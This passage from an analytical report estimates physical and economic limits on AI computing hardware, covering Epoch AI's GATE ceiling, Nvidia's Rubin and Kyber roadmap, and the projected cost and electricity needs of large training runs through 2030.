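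The estimate is optimistic because its wire lengths cover only the arithmetic units. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching one bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules, while a whole 16-bit operation takes about 0.15. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as using it once, so a program that generates text for one user would fall far short of the limit.

The estimate, however, applies only to digital chips that keep memory and arithmetic separate and turn the stored energy into heat each time they switch. It excludes analog and optical computing, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible circuits. Reversible circuits recover most of the energy from each switch, so in principle they can go below Landauer's minimum, but Ho and colleagues call them very challenging to build in CMOS. None of these alternatives has replaced ordinary chips for training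 large models, though that could change by 2043.

### The ceiling in GATE

Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. An H100 running for five years uses about $3,000 worth at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of its $30,000 price. If chips kept getting cheaper and electricity did not, electricity would eventually become the main cost and set a minimum price for computing. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, uses this idea to set a maximum for how many operations per year a dollar of hardware can provide:

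maximum = operations per joule × joules per dollar ÷ years of use

Epoch AI starts from Ho and colleagues' estimate of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. It assumes that electricity falls from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to 1 cent, so that a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules, and that owners spread the cost over ten years. This gives 10²³ operations per year per dollar, rounded down. Current hardware provides about 10¹⁸, since an H100 costs $30,000 and does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² a year.

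The gap is a factor of 100,000, or 16.6 doublings. Closing it would take 28 years if each doubling took 1.7 years, Epoch AI's rate for 2023 to 2025, and 37 years if each took 2.2. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, launch prices doubled every 5.03 years. Together with the growth in 16-bit speed, this implies that speed per dollar doubled about every two years, which is between those two rates.

Several of the inputs are open to question, and changing them moves the date by decades:

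| Assumption | Maximum per dollar per year | Doublings left | Years at 1.7 to 2.2 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's default | 10²³ | 16.6 | 28–37 |
| Electricity stays at 10 cents | 10²² | 13.3 | 23–29 |
| 16-bit numbers at both ends | 10²² | 13.3 | 23–29 |
| Both of these changes | 10²¹ | 10.0 | 17–22 |
| Top of Epoch AI's range | 10²⁵ | 23.3 | 40–51 |

The third row corrects for number length, because the figure for current hardware counts 16-bit operations and the maximum counts 4-bit ones. Shorter numbers account for a factor of more than ten in the 100,000. The formula also omits the price of the chip, so reaching the maximum would require hardware that costs almost nothing compared with the electricity it uses. Epoch AI acknowledges that other bottlenecks may come first and allows a 100-fold error in either direction, which gives a range of 10²¹ to 10²⁵.

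Steady doubling right up to a ceiling is also unlikely. In GATE, growth slows in proportion to the distance left on a logarithmic scale:

growth = underlying rate × log(maximum ÷ current) ÷ log(maximum ÷ starting value)

The underlying growth rate starts at 27.5% a year, well below the recent 49%. Growth slows to half the underlying rate when a dollar buys 316 times as much computing power as in 2025, which is halfway to the maximum on a logarithmic scale. If the underlying rate stayed constant, reaching that point would take 29 years, compared with 21 without the slowdown, and hardware would never quite reach the maximum.

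The underlying rate depends on research. With Epoch AI's default values, ten times the research spending raises it by 38%, and each tenfold gain in price-performance lowers it by 16% because the easier improvements are gone. AI systems that design chips could add a great deal of research effort, but by these values only an enormous increase would change the date much. New hardware not based on CMOS would matter more because it would raise the maximum.

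### Nvidia's next chips

Nvidia's product plans are a better guide to the next few years than physics. In its results for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72 racks had shipped. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the largest cloud companies got Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for the first Blackwell racks. Nvidia plans to follow with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and an entirely new design, Feynman, in 2028.

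These are all Nvidia's own figures. The revenue figure is reliable because it comes from published accounts, but the chip's specifications explain only part of the claim that Rubin produces ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. Compared with the B200, a Rubin GPU has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and 3.5 times the peak speed at 4 bits, before allowing for any increase in power. The rest would have to come from faster links between chips, better software and the choice of a workload that Blackwell handles badly. In the outside tests described earlier, H100s and B200s usually reached 80–85% of their rated speed, which is a reason to expect less than a tenfold gain in ordinary use.

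The later racks are in more doubt than the chips. Links between GPUs are much faster within a rack than between racks, so a bigger rack lets more GPUs work on one large model. The current design holds 72. Nvidia planned a successor for 2027, called Kyber, that would hold 144 Rubin Ultra packages, but in July the analyst firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed to 2028.

Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to a single circuit board. The board has 78 layers, covers close to a square metre and replaces more than 20,000 cables, and each of its copper tracks has to carry 448 gigabits per second without distorting the signal. Nvidia had a stopgap that joined two current racks back to back, but reportedly dropped it when its biggest customers objected. SemiAnalysis does not expect optical links to be fully ready before Feynman. In *Nvidia*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) describe a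 larger system from the company's March conference, with 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs. That system is also under threat because it needs optical links to connect its eight racks.

Nvidia replied only that "our roadmap is intact" and would not say whether it meant the original schedule. Later that month Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin machines but did not address the delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Suppliers in Taiwan said the chip schedule was unlikely to change (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). Both accounts could be right if Rubin Ultra arrives in 2027 in the old 72-GPU racks. Buyers would then get faster chips but no larger groups of them. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* describes this as an opening for AMD and Google.

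### The cost of a training run in 2030

Grok 4's training run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak would need 350 million hours to do that much arithmetic, which would cost about $1 billion at the November 2026 rental price of $2.95 an hour. The table shows the projected cost of the same amount of computation from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 in three cases.

| Case | Assumed improvement in price-performance | Gain by end of 2030 | Peak 16-bit operations per dollar of rent | Cost of the run |
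|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | – | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | $1 billion |
| Recent trend | 49% a year | 4.9× | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ | $200 million |
| Slower long-run trend | doubling every 2.5 years | 3.0× | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | $330 million |
| Continued shortage | none until the end of 2028, then doubling every 2.5 years | 1.7× | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | $570 million |

The slower rate is the one Epoch AI found for GPUs from 2006 to 2021. The shortage case is based on memory makers expecting supply to stay tight into 2028, but worse cases are possible. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. If rents rose another 28%, as B200 rents did between May and November, the cost of the run would reach nearly $1.3 billion before it started to fall.

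The middle case seems the most likely. The 49% rate depended heavily on one new generation of chips and its 4-bit arithmetic. But rents start unusually high, and they could fall faster than hardware improves if the shortage ended early. In every case, better methods should cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability further than the table shows.

### Money and electricity

Fivefold annual growth in training compute for the largest models will probably end before 2030. Cheaper hardware has supplied only about a quarter of the recent growth, so the trend depends more on spending. If it continued until the end of 2030, the largest run would use about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, 625 times as many as Grok 4. Renting the chips for that run would cost roughly $130 billion in the recent-trend case, $210 billion in the slower case and $360 billion in the shortage case. A company that owned its chips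 would pay less and could use them again afterwards. Still, the lowest figure equals the total revenue Nvidia expects for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

Spending shows little sign of stopping. Nvidia's revenue rose 103% in a year. Kerravala reports that the company raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to about 75% and has supply agreements that run to the end of the decade. Shilov puts its commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Nvidia profits from this spending and so has an incentive to sound confident, but it still forecasts slower growth than in the past year.

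Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, is more sceptical that the chips will earn back their cost. He cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's output falls 70–80% in two years, and notes that new hardware can take a long time to produce anything. Microsoft had its first GB200 rack running in October 2024, but OpenAI released no model trained on such racks until at least December 2025. So far, rental prices in 2026 have not shown such a rapid loss of value. In March, a one-year H100 contract cost as much as it had nearly two years earlier. If the shortage ends, though, the value of older chips could soon fall as fast as the analysis assumes, and lenders would have good reason to lend less.

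Chip factories may limit growth sooner than lenders do. Epoch AI notes that a chip plant takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, and GATE includes a penalty for expanding too quickly. With its default values, adding 50% to the world's stock of computing in a year raises the price per unit to 3.75 times normal, and doubling the stock raises it to ten times normal. That penalty looks too severe for recent years, when the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew 2.5-fold a year and the H100's price fell slightly. But it represents the kind of effect seen in the memory and rental prices of 2026.

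The price of electricity is unlikely to stop the trend. Lockwood estimates that powering a gigawatt of GPUs costs about $850 million a year, at $100 per megawatt-hour. In a training run the size of Grok 4's, H100s would use about 245 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $25 million at that price, or 2.5% of the cost of renting the chips.

The amount of electricity needed is a bigger problem. If efficiency improves from the H100's level at the 16-bit rate, doubling every 1.57 years for four years, the run of 3 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 26,000 gigawatt-hours. Over six months, that is a constant 6 gigawatts for the chips alone, the output of about six large nuclear reactors. If efficiency instead doubled every 2.7 years, the run would need nearly 13 gigawatts. A developer could divide the work among several sites, but would have to keep them synchronised over much slower links than those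 inside a data centre.
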